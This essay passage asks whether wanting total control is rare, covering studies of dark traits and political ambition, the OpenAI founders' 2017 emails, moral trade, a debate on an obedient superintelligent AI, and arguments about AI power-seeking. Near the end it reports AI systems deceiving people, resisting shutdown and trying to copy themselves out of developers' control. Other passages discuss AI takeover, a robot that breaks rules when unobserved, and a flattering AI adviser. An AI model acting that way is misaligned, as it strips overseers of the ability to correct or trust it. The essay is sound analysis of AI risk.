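Several studies have found that people with dark traits are more interested in political office. In 2017, Julie Blais and Scott Pruysers found that students who scored higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism were more likely to think they were qualified for a political career and would succeed in one. *Why Do They Run?* (2019), which they wrote with Philip Chen, compared the Dark Triad with a broader model of personality and found that honesty-humility, extraversion and narcissism were especially good predictors of wanting to run for office.

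The traits seem to attract people to different parts of politics. Peterson and Palmer (2019), in *The Dark Triad and nascent political ambition*, found that people high in Machiavellianism expected to enjoy campaigning. Narcissists felt qualified for office and had thought about running, but they were less interested in campaigning, so many of them may never reach office.

The largest effect comes from a survey of 804 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Peterson and Palmer (2021), in *The Dark is Rising*, found that people at the top of the combined Dark Triad scale were about 60 percentage points more likely than those at the bottom to have thought many times about running for office. They held characteristics such as age, income and education constant.

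This result looks too strong. The three dark traits had correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with each other, so the questions barely distinguished manipulators from narcissists. People with darker personalities also reported more charitable activity, which is odd because these traits are supposed to involve selfishness. Both results would be expected if some participants agreed with most of the statements to finish quickly. Those participants would also have been likely to say they had often thought about running.

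All these studies measured whether people wanted office. Van de Wardt and colleagues also asked whether people had run for it. They measured honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. Low honesty-humility largely overlaps with the Dark Triad.

| Answer | Predicted chance at lowest honesty-humility | Predicted chance at highest |
|---|---|---|
| Has thought about running | 38% | 13% |
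| Feels at least somewhat qualified | 65% | 29% |
| Has been asked to run | 14% | 6% |
| Has run | 21% | 2% |

The last row comes closest to a measured value of k. People who scored lowest on honesty-humility were about ten times as likely to have run as those who scored highest. But k should compare people who have a trait with everyone else, and roughly 8% of the whole sample said they had run, so k for the lowest scorers is a little under three. Very few people score that low, and between the 25th and 75th percentiles the chance of having run fell by just three percentage points.

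Even this k may be too high. In the sample, 773 people said they had run for office, but only 225 said they had thought many times about running. Some may have let a party add their names to a local list without much thought, but others probably answered carelessly or lied. Clicking at random produces a score around the middle of the honesty-humility scale, which is below the average. Both careless answers and lies would make candidates look less honest than they are.

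An earlier study by Gijs Schumacher and Ingo Zettler found the opposite in Denmark, where candidates for parliament described themselves as more honest and humble than the general population did. Candidates have a strong reason to describe themselves that way, but parties also have good reason to turn away obviously dishonest people, because voters say they prefer honest politicians. So k could be below one by the time candidates reach a national ballot.

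In business, Paul Babiak and colleagues (2010) used the checklist to assess 203 American managers and executives whom their companies had chosen for training. Eight of them, about 4%, scored at least 30. If the population rate is 1.2%, the formula gives a k between three and four. However, k would have been below two if only four people had scored that high. The companies had also volunteered to take part, so they may not be typical.

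With a k of three and a prevalence of 1.2%, about 3.5% of powerful people would be psychopaths, and a group of ten would have a 30% chance of including at least one. With a prevalence of 4.5%, the share would be about 12% and the chance 73%. Whether a group of ten leaders probably includes a psychopath therefore depends on the instrument used to measure prevalence.

A country's institutions can also select for good qualities. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues used records of the whole Swedish population to compare politicians with the people they represent. For men, they had scores from the intelligence and leadership tests that the army gave conscripts. Politicians scored well above average on both, and higher than their own brothers. Politicians also came from a wide range of social backgrounds.

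The Swedish result shows that high office doesn't simply go to whoever wants it most. But neither score measures what a person wants power for. Stalin was able and hard-working, and a competent ruler with a totalising desire would do more damage than an incompetent one. Sweden's strong parties and low corruption also make it a poor guide to countries where people gain power through coups.

### Malevolent leaders and the long-term future

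*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that leaders with dark traits could harm the whole future of humanity. It calls people malevolent if they have at least some highly elevated Dark Tetrad traits, and its main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Hitler had people film the executions of the men who plotted to kill him.

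They first argue that malevolent people often rise to power. Such people tend to crave power and fame, and where rivals settle disputes by betrayal and murder, anyone unwilling to do the same is at a disadvantage. Malevolent leaders have caused some of the greatest catastrophes in history.

So far, these catastrophes have ended, partly because the leaders died. Althaus and Baumann, like MacAskill, fear that technology could change this. A Hitler or Stalin who uploaded his mind to a computer and commanded a powerful AI could rule Earth, and eventually the observable universe, forever, with nobody left to restrain his cruelty.

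The evidence connecting malevolent leaders to wider dangers, such as war and extremism, is fairly weak. Researchers can't test the personalities of dead dictators. Historians may also look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good, which would make malevolence seem a better explanation of atrocities than it is.

Political instability and extreme ideologies may matter more than personality, and Althaus and Baumann accept that ideologies have probably had a much bigger effect on history. But they point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm, so who is in charge still matters. Dark traits and ideology are also hard to separate, because people with these traits are more likely to support political violence and extreme movements.

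A different objection is that Hitler, Stalin and Mao are unusual even among dictators. Most dictators since the Second World War have wanted to stay in office, get rich and avoid prison or death. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire for 32 years, built himself palaces and moved money abroad, but he had no plan for humanity. Dictators who purge their officers or set up rival armies may only be trying to prevent coups. If a ruler's predecessors died because they spared their rivals, even a fairly ordinary man might conclude that sparing his own is too dangerous.

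Some dictators with limited territorial aims have wanted their order to last. In 1969, Francisco Franco of Spain told the nation that he was leaving everything "tied up, and well tied up", having chosen Prince Juan Carlos as his successor. His plan met the duration condition but covered only one country. Franco died in 1975, but the new king supported free elections, which Spain held in 1977.

This is a strong objection to the idea that dictators commonly have totalising desires, but a weaker one to Althaus and Baumann, whose scenario doesn't require such desires. A dictator who wants to rule until he dies has a limited aim only because he is mortal. If technology let him live indefinitely, he would want to rule indefinitely, even if he had never thought about the year 3000. Fear of foreign enemies could also lead him to seek control beyond his own country.

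People can also fail to recognise a malevolent leader in time. Harry Truman thought Stalin would keep his agreements, and Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for too long. Althaus and Baumann argue that the most dangerous people have enough self-control to avoid prison and a diagnosis, so studies of prisoners and patients miss them. The questionnaires in the studies of ambition have the same weakness, since an intelligent manipulator can see which answers would expose him.

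Removing the competition for power would reduce selection. If countries filled offices by lottery, k would be one for every trait, so the people in power would be exactly as likely to be malevolent as everyone else. Althaus and Baumann write in a footnote that this would be true of both lotteries and inheritance. It is doubtful for inheritance, because the founder of a dynasty often had to fight for his throne, and his children share his genes and grow up at his court. Their essay lists both Kim Il-sung of North Korea and his son Kim Jong-il, who inherited power, as malevolent dictators.

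### The OpenAI emails of 2017

A dispute among OpenAI's founders shows how people near a possible source of great power can come to suspect each other of wanting all of it. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. They hoped to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people), or AGI, for everyone's benefit. By 2017 they thought they would need far more money than donors would give, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company and who would control it.

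In September 2017, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but Sutskever wrote that the negotiations had shown how important absolute control was to him. He reminded Musk that they had founded OpenAI partly because they feared Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship. He argued that it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

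Sutskever also wrote in the email that he and Brockman didn't understand why Altman cared so much about being chief executive, and that Altman's stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it related to his political goals.

Musk had written earlier that month that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly, and he proposed a board that would grow to at least 12 people. He replied to Sutskever's email that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he would be a fool paying for them to create a start-up. In his 2024 lawsuit, which made many of the emails public, he accused Altman and Brockman of using a charitable mission to win his support and then turning the organisation to their own profit.

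In the 2017 exchange, Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. In 2024, OpenAI said that Musk had wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the role of chief executive. OpenAI said it refused because absolute control by any individual would have gone against its mission. Hassabis took no part in the exchange and has since argued for international bodies to oversee the development of AGI.

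Each side had an interest in its version of events, and the emails don't show that anyone had a totalising desire. Founders often insist on control because they fear losing their company, and Musk was being asked to provide much of the money. Sutskever warned about what the structure would allow, but didn't accuse Musk of planning a dictatorship. A person could want to run the company that builds AGI, and expect to run it better than anyone else, without wanting to decide how people live from then on.

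The founders believed that whoever controlled AGI might control far more than a company, so they couldn't treat their disagreement as an ordinary dispute over shares. After working with Musk and Altman for almost two years, Sutskever and Brockman still could not tell how much power either man wanted or why.

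## What follows if the desire is rare

Sutskever and Brockman wanted to know what two particular men would do with great power, which they could not have learned from a figure for humanity as a whole. Other questions about the future depend on what people in general want. Writers have cited most people's modest ambitions to argue that groups with different values could share the universe, that a single ruler might govern well, and that AI systems that learn by imitating people would not try to take over. Each argument requires something different to be rare, and in a different group.

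### A universe large enough to share

The argument about sharing has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Most people have satiable preferences, so a small part of the universe's resources would give them almost everything they want.
2. A few people have linear preferences and would benefit from every additional galaxy.
3. The two groups can make agreements and keep them.
4. Both groups can therefore get almost everything they want.

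In Forethought's essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a world where most people have common-sense moral views and would be almost fully satisfied with a utopia in the Milky Way. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the universe to contain as much wellbeing as possible. The majority keeps the Milky Way, and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy. Each group then gets close to the best future it could have.

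Suppose a billion galaxies beyond the Milky Way are within reach and one person in 1,000 is a total utilitarian. If everyone received an equal share, the utilitarians would control about a million of those galaxies, or 0.1% of what they could use. The other 999 million would belong to people who have little use for any galaxy but the Milky Way. If those people gave their distant galaxies to the utilitarians, they would lose almost nothing, and the utilitarians would have 1,000 times as many.

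But someone who has no use for a galaxy has no reason to give it away either, so the utilitarians need something to offer. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can buy most of them with a small fraction of the world's wealth, because most collectors would rather have the money. The utilitarians could offer their share of the Milky Way, which matters no more to them than any other galaxy. If they don't discount the future, they could also trade goods that people can enjoy now for galaxies that nobody will reach for millions of years.

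Philosophers call such exchanges moral trade when people make them to improve the world by their own standards. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such trade is the most likely route to a near-best future, but only under the right conditions. They expect superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to help by finding deals that people would miss and making contracts that nobody can break.

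People who want few resources can still prevent the deal. A farmer may need only a few acres but be unable to bear anyone, anywhere, worshipping a different god. No amount of land would persuade him to accept a deal that allows other religions. The deal can work only if such wishes are rare or weak among the people whose agreement it needs.

A mild wish to control the long-term future could do as much damage as a strong one if enough people shared it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that under majority rule, the majority could ban things that it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. Nearly half of Indonesian adults would put scripture above the will of the majority in their own country, but no survey seems to have asked whether they care what happens in other galaxies.

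### How the bargain could fail

Two groups with linear preferences usually have little to trade. If one wants galaxies full of happy people and the other wants galaxies full of shrines, each galaxy one group gains is lost to the other. Both can do better only if the same resources serve both goals. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. But this kind of compromise is unlikely to satisfy groups that each want something very specific.

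Having similar values can even make a deal harder. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which god, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob could each make a better deal with Claudia than with each other, because no act of worship would serve both gods.

The number of incompatible linear views therefore matters more than the number of people who hold them. If a billion people all wanted the same kind of happy galaxy, none of them would lose anything to the others. If ten small groups of equal power each wanted a different kind, each could expect only about a tenth of what it wanted. Altruists would probably have many rivals, even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right in their guess that altruists are ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people overall.

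A weak linear preference can also turn a contented majority into a rival, depending on when the bargaining happens. Economists often model bargaining with the Nash bargaining solution, which is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would have without a deal.

Suppose that the majority values the Milky Way at 100 points and each of a billion other galaxies at one ten-millionth of a point, so that all the others together are worth another 100 points. The utilitarians value each of the others equally. If neither side has anything without a deal, and the majority gets the Milky Way and x other galaxies, the product is

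(100 + x/10,000,000) × (1,000,000,000 − x).

The product is largest when x is zero, so the majority takes only the Milky Way. But if the majority already owned the Milky Way when the bargaining began, its gain would be only x/10,000,000. The product would then be largest when x is 500 million, and the majority would take half of the other galaxies, even though its values had not changed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point without these numbers. If people bargained now, they might get most of what they want from goods that soon satisfy them. Once they were very rich, they would already have those goods, and only their unlimited wants would be left to bargain over. The rarity of linear preferences today therefore helps most if people reach agreement before they become very rich.

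Threats could spoil even a bargain that would benefit everyone. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. She can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world would have been better without her.

Threats that people carry out could also cancel much of the good, because harm may take fewer resources to produce than happiness, or may matter more. Suppose 1% of all resources went into carrying out threats, and the other 99% were used well. If each unit spent on threats did 100 times as much harm as each other unit did good, the harm would slightly outweigh the good. A single group could make threats on this scale, so the danger could remain even if people like Alice were rare.

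People with good values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of what they own to people who do make them. A legal system might prevent this, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure everyone would accept one or that it would last. They have not studied threats closely, and say other researchers have published little on them, partly because writing about threats can make them more likely.

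A bargain also needs several parties with some power. If ten people chosen at random held all the power, there would be about a 1% chance that any of them shared a view held by one person in 1,000. With 1,000 people chosen at random, the chance would be 63%. If one person held all the power, nobody else could bargain, and the outcome would depend on what that person wanted.

### Rule by one person

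Some people think a single ruler could still produce a very good future. When MacAskill and Moorhouse shared drafts of their essay, a surprising number of readers thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and doing it.

Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, and the pseudonymous cousin_it debated a similar question in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026). They exchanged drafts privately for about a month, over roughly ten rounds of revision, and still disagreed when they published the final versions. Both would rather nobody built a superintelligent AI that obeys particular people, but they disagree about how bad the result would be if somebody did.

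Herd is guardedly optimistic, for these reasons:

1. Most people wish others more good than harm.
2. Fear and rivalry bring out the worst in rulers, and a ruler with a loyal superintelligent AI and no rivals would be free of both.
3. Such a ruler could make everyone's life better at almost no cost to himself.
4. Most people who gained such power would therefore use it well, and would become better people over time.

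Herd accepts that power and cruelty have gone together in history, but he blames the cruelty on competition for power. No ruler has ever been completely secure, so he thinks the historical record is a poor guide to what a secure one would do. Hobbes was less hopeful, since he expected some secure kings to look for new conquests.

cousin_it expects terrible outcomes, because people have usually fared worse when their rulers were less accountable. The main example is Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly. He was the same man in both places, so his temperament cannot explain the difference. But he also profited from Congolese labour, so the example does not show that the difference in power was the only cause.

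An AI-assisted ruler would not need anyone's labour, but cousin_it replies that the early United States did not need Native Americans' labour either, and this did not protect them. The ruler might prefer to fill his territory with creatures of his own design. If he did want to help people, he could still force his religion or ideology on them. A wise AI adviser might restrain him, but rulers like agreement, so he would probably choose an AI that flattered him.

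A ruler could do all of this without a totalising desire. If he already controls everything, he can do enormous harm by not caring what happens to other people. Evidence that few people want to control the long-term future is therefore not enough to support Herd's conclusion, which also requires goodwill to be common and to last when nobody can hold the ruler to account.

A reader of the debate doubted that comfort would make a ruler wiser, because people often improve through difficulties they would not have chosen. The reader imagined giving absolute power to a three-year-old who never faces a challenge unless he asks for one. Herd replied that a ruler would not need to change, because an average person's values would already produce good results if a superintelligent AI carried them out.

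This depends on the ruler being close to average. In the same reply, Herd guesses that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but adds that malevolent people are over-represented in positions of power. He puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1–10% for the people most likely to gain control of a superintelligent AI, though he is very uncertain. Selection could easily raise a trait's frequency from 1% in the general population to nearly 10% among those people.

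According to Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, the people most likely to seize power with advanced AI are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the projects that build the most advanced systems. The ruler would almost certainly not be a random person, and we can infer little about such a small and unusual group from an estimate of how kind or modest people are on average.

Even a small chance of a bad ruler can outweigh a large chance of a good one. Suppose that a good ruler produces a future worth 1, a horrible ruler produces one worth −L, and the chance of a horrible ruler is q. The expected value is

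(1 − q) − qL,

which is positive only if L is less than (1 − q)/q. If q is 1%, the horrible future can be up to 99 times as bad as the good one is good. If q is 10%, it can be only 9 times as bad. Herd's range therefore covers both acceptable and unacceptable gambles for anyone who thinks that L is between 9 and 99.

A small group might be safer than one person. If each of ten rulers had an independent 10% chance of being horrible, there would be a 65% chance that at least one was, but only about a one-in-7,000 chance that a majority were. Herd thinks a group would avoid most of the danger if its members decided together and the AI would not help any of them overthrow the others. Without that safeguard, the outcome could depend more on the worst member than on the average one.

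Herd accepts concentrated power mainly because he considers the alternative worse. If everyone had an obedient AI that could invent new weapons or build a still more capable AI, one vicious person might be able to cause a catastrophe. Even one such person in a million would then be too many. Extreme motives are much less dangerous when a catastrophe requires many people to cooperate.

cousin_it expects ordinary people's AI systems to be useful mainly for self-reliance and for resisting the powerful, because defences would improve as well. Someone else's AI could cure a virus made in a basement, and the police could shoot down an assassin's drone. Another reader objected that a single weapon with no good defence would be enough to put society at the mercy of any small group. The choice between concentrating and spreading power therefore depends at least as much on weapons and defences as on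 human motives.

Herd also expects good people to overcome their moral objections to a bloodless takeover if a reliable AI tells them that everyone may die otherwise. If he is right, moral restraint would protect the world less than it does now. Rival groups could receive the same warning, and each could conclude that it had to take control first.

### AI that learns by imitating people

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, first learn by predicting text that people have written. If people rarely try to control everything, systems that imitate them might also rarely try.

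1. Very few people try to gain total control over humanity.
2. A good imitation of a person does what a person would do in the same situation.
3. An AI that imitated people well would therefore very rarely try to gain total control.

One objection is that nobody has ever had the opportunity to control the long-term future, so an AI that was able to take over would have no human example to copy.

A defender of the argument can point out that people often stop seeking power long before they have as much as they could get. Someone who receives $10 million will usually invest it safely and enjoy the income rather than risk it for a chance at $10 trillion. An AI with the same habits would also stop early, so it might never come close to total control.

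This is a reasonable prediction for an AI that gains power slowly, as people usually do. It is much weaker for an AI that suddenly gets the chance to take control. In that case, the prediction holds only if few people would want control given the same chance, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Writing is also a biased sample of what people do. Libraries contain far more pages about Napoleon than about any contented shopkeeper of his time, so conquerors are much more common in writing than they were in the population. Much of that writing condemns them, so a system that learns from it may also learn that people disapprove of conquest.

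The number of copies matters too. If an AI system carried out a billion tasks and behaved like a would-be emperor in one in a million of them, it would do so 1,000 times. Most of these attempts would be harmless because the system would lack the means. But as in Herd's example of people with weapons, a low rate is reassuring only as long as no single attempt can succeed.

### The wish for approval

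Imitation may also copy people's behaviour without copying its cause. Steven Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that a process in the brain keeps people from being ruthless planners most of the time. He calls this process Approval Reward, and it makes people feel good when others think well of them.

In Byrnes's account, the drive for approval works most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. One person feels good if the other seems pleased with what he is doing, and bad if she seems upset. He comes to feel the same way when he merely imagines what she would think, and to take pride in following rules even when nobody is watching.

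Byrnes thinks people can carry out long plans because they feel proud of them along the way. An 18-year-old who wants to become a doctor takes a chemistry class partly because she feels proud of it now, and someone saving for a car enjoys telling friends about the plan. People are suspicious of someone who pursues a distant goal through steps that nobody admires. If Byrnes is right, most people would find it hard to sustain a plan to rule the world because each step would make them ashamed.

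Many AI systems learn by reinforcement, which means they receive numerical rewards and come to act in ways that earn more. Byrnes argues that this would not produce pride in good behaviour. If someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, the robot would learn to want people to notice it following them, and might break the rules when it thought nobody would find out.

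Byrnes therefore expects future AI that learns mainly by reinforcement to lack Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately build it in, which nobody yet knows how to do. Language models behave somewhat as if they had it, because they imitate people who do. He takes no side on whether this will last as the models become more powerful, since he doesn't expect them to lead to AI as capable as people.

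Byrnes's account of the brain is a hypothesis, and he says researchers have not worked out all the details. If it is broadly right, though, the rarity of totalising desires among people is weak evidence about machines that lack this part of human psychology.

The wish for approval can also encourage the desire for control. Byrnes says it leads people to seek status and to punish those who break social norms. Someone whose friends all admire a plan to impose one faith on the world will feel proud of each step towards it. An AI that copied this wish perfectly would still need to care about the approval of the right people.

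### Whether most agents would seek total power

An AI could also seek control for reasons unrelated to human psychology. Many writers on AI risk argue that almost any capable agent will seek power because power helps with almost any goal, an idea they call instrumental convergence. Tarsney's model of absolute power supports a version of this idea. But Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the best-known arguments for it do not justify fears that AI will disempower humanity.

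Thorstad, a philosopher, separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Goal Realization: power would help many agents achieve their goals.
- Goal Pursuit: many agents are likely to seek power.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: many agents are likely to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that "precious few pursue global power", partly because most people would fail and partly because most find ruling the world unappealing. He offers no survey to support this, but his argument illustrates how people can want some power without wanting all of it.

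He then examines a theorem by the researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues. In one of their examples, an agent can shut itself down permanently or enter one of two rooms with several places to visit. Suppose it values shutdown above all else. Most ways of shuffling its values among the possible states would put the highest value somewhere in the rooms, because the rooms contain more states. Turner's group proved, roughly, that keeping more options open is the better choice under at least as many shufflings as the alternative is.

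Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what values a shuffling might have produced, so the number of terrible things it could do does not make it likely to do any of them. For example, he would help an old lady across the street, even though there are many ways to rob, blackmail or murder her and most shufflings of his values would favour one of them.

He also shows that the theorem's result is easy to change. Suppose an agent could enter "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where it would do nothing but count sheep and could never leave. If the network were large enough, most shufflings would favour going there. So either AI developers could make their systems safe by telling them about Dreamland, or counting options is a poor way to predict what an agent will do.

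This is a strong objection to inferring an agent's desires from the number of options it has. It is a weaker reason to expect AI systems to have good values. Thorstad turned out well because of his genes and upbringing, and nobody knows whether training will give a powerful AI similarly good values. Some of his evidence is that GPT-4o, a much older model, refused when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But the Swiss students also knew what a responsible leader should do, and many of them did something else once they had power.

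Thorstad argues against the claim that a wide range of agents would seek total power. If he is right that most would not, a few still might, and the danger would depend on what those few could do.

### Whether AI needs long-term goals

Developers may be able to avoid giving AI systems the kind of desire that leads them to want total control. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that a safe AI only has to follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and need not share people's hopes for the distant future or have any of its own.

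Carlsmith divides an AI's motives into four parts: how much it wants the power it could gain, how satisfied it would be without taking over, how much it dislikes the means of taking over, and how much it fears failure. It will try to take over only if its desire for power outweighs the other three. *Can the AI be satisfied* argued that one unlimited want makes a whole set of wants unlimited. Carlsmith replies that even an AI with such a want might not act on it unless taking over has almost no downside.

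An AI usually seeks power over the world because it has long-term goals, which it could acquire by accident or by design. Carlsmith takes design more seriously, because companies will want AI systems that can pursue a result for years. But he sees no strong commercial reason to build one whose goals cover the whole universe for the rest of time. Many useful tasks, such as checking another system for suspicious behaviour, need no long-term goal.

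Carlsmith would like an AI that has to pursue a distant result to do so only because its instructions require it. He compares this with a person who refuses to lie. She will not lie today even if it would save her from telling five lies later, because she is not trying to minimise the number of lies she tells in her life. Similarly, an AI that refused to seize power would not seize it today to prevent a worse seizure tomorrow.

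An AI of this kind could be safe without closely resembling people, so its safety would not depend on how rare totalising desires are among people. But Carlsmith acknowledges two serious difficulties. An AI that will not lie may find a way to take over without lying. And an AI will break its rules when enough is at stake if they carry too little weight, but may be too cautious to be useful if they carry too much.

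Evidence from existing systems is mixed. Carlsmith, who wrote the essay shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, says that AI systems have deceived people, resisted shutdown and tried to copy themselves out of their developers' control. In most cases, they seem to have been pursuing goals that are easy to understand, such as being helpful, avoiding harm or finishing a task. Some cases could also be interpreted as signs that the systems had come to value power or survival for its own sake.

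Carlsmith had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI seeking power for a strange long-term goal of its own, though he warned that this could change fast. So the cases he describes are not evidence that AI systems have totalising desires. They show that a system can resist human control without such a desire, much as a president who only wants to finish his reforms may refuse to leave office.
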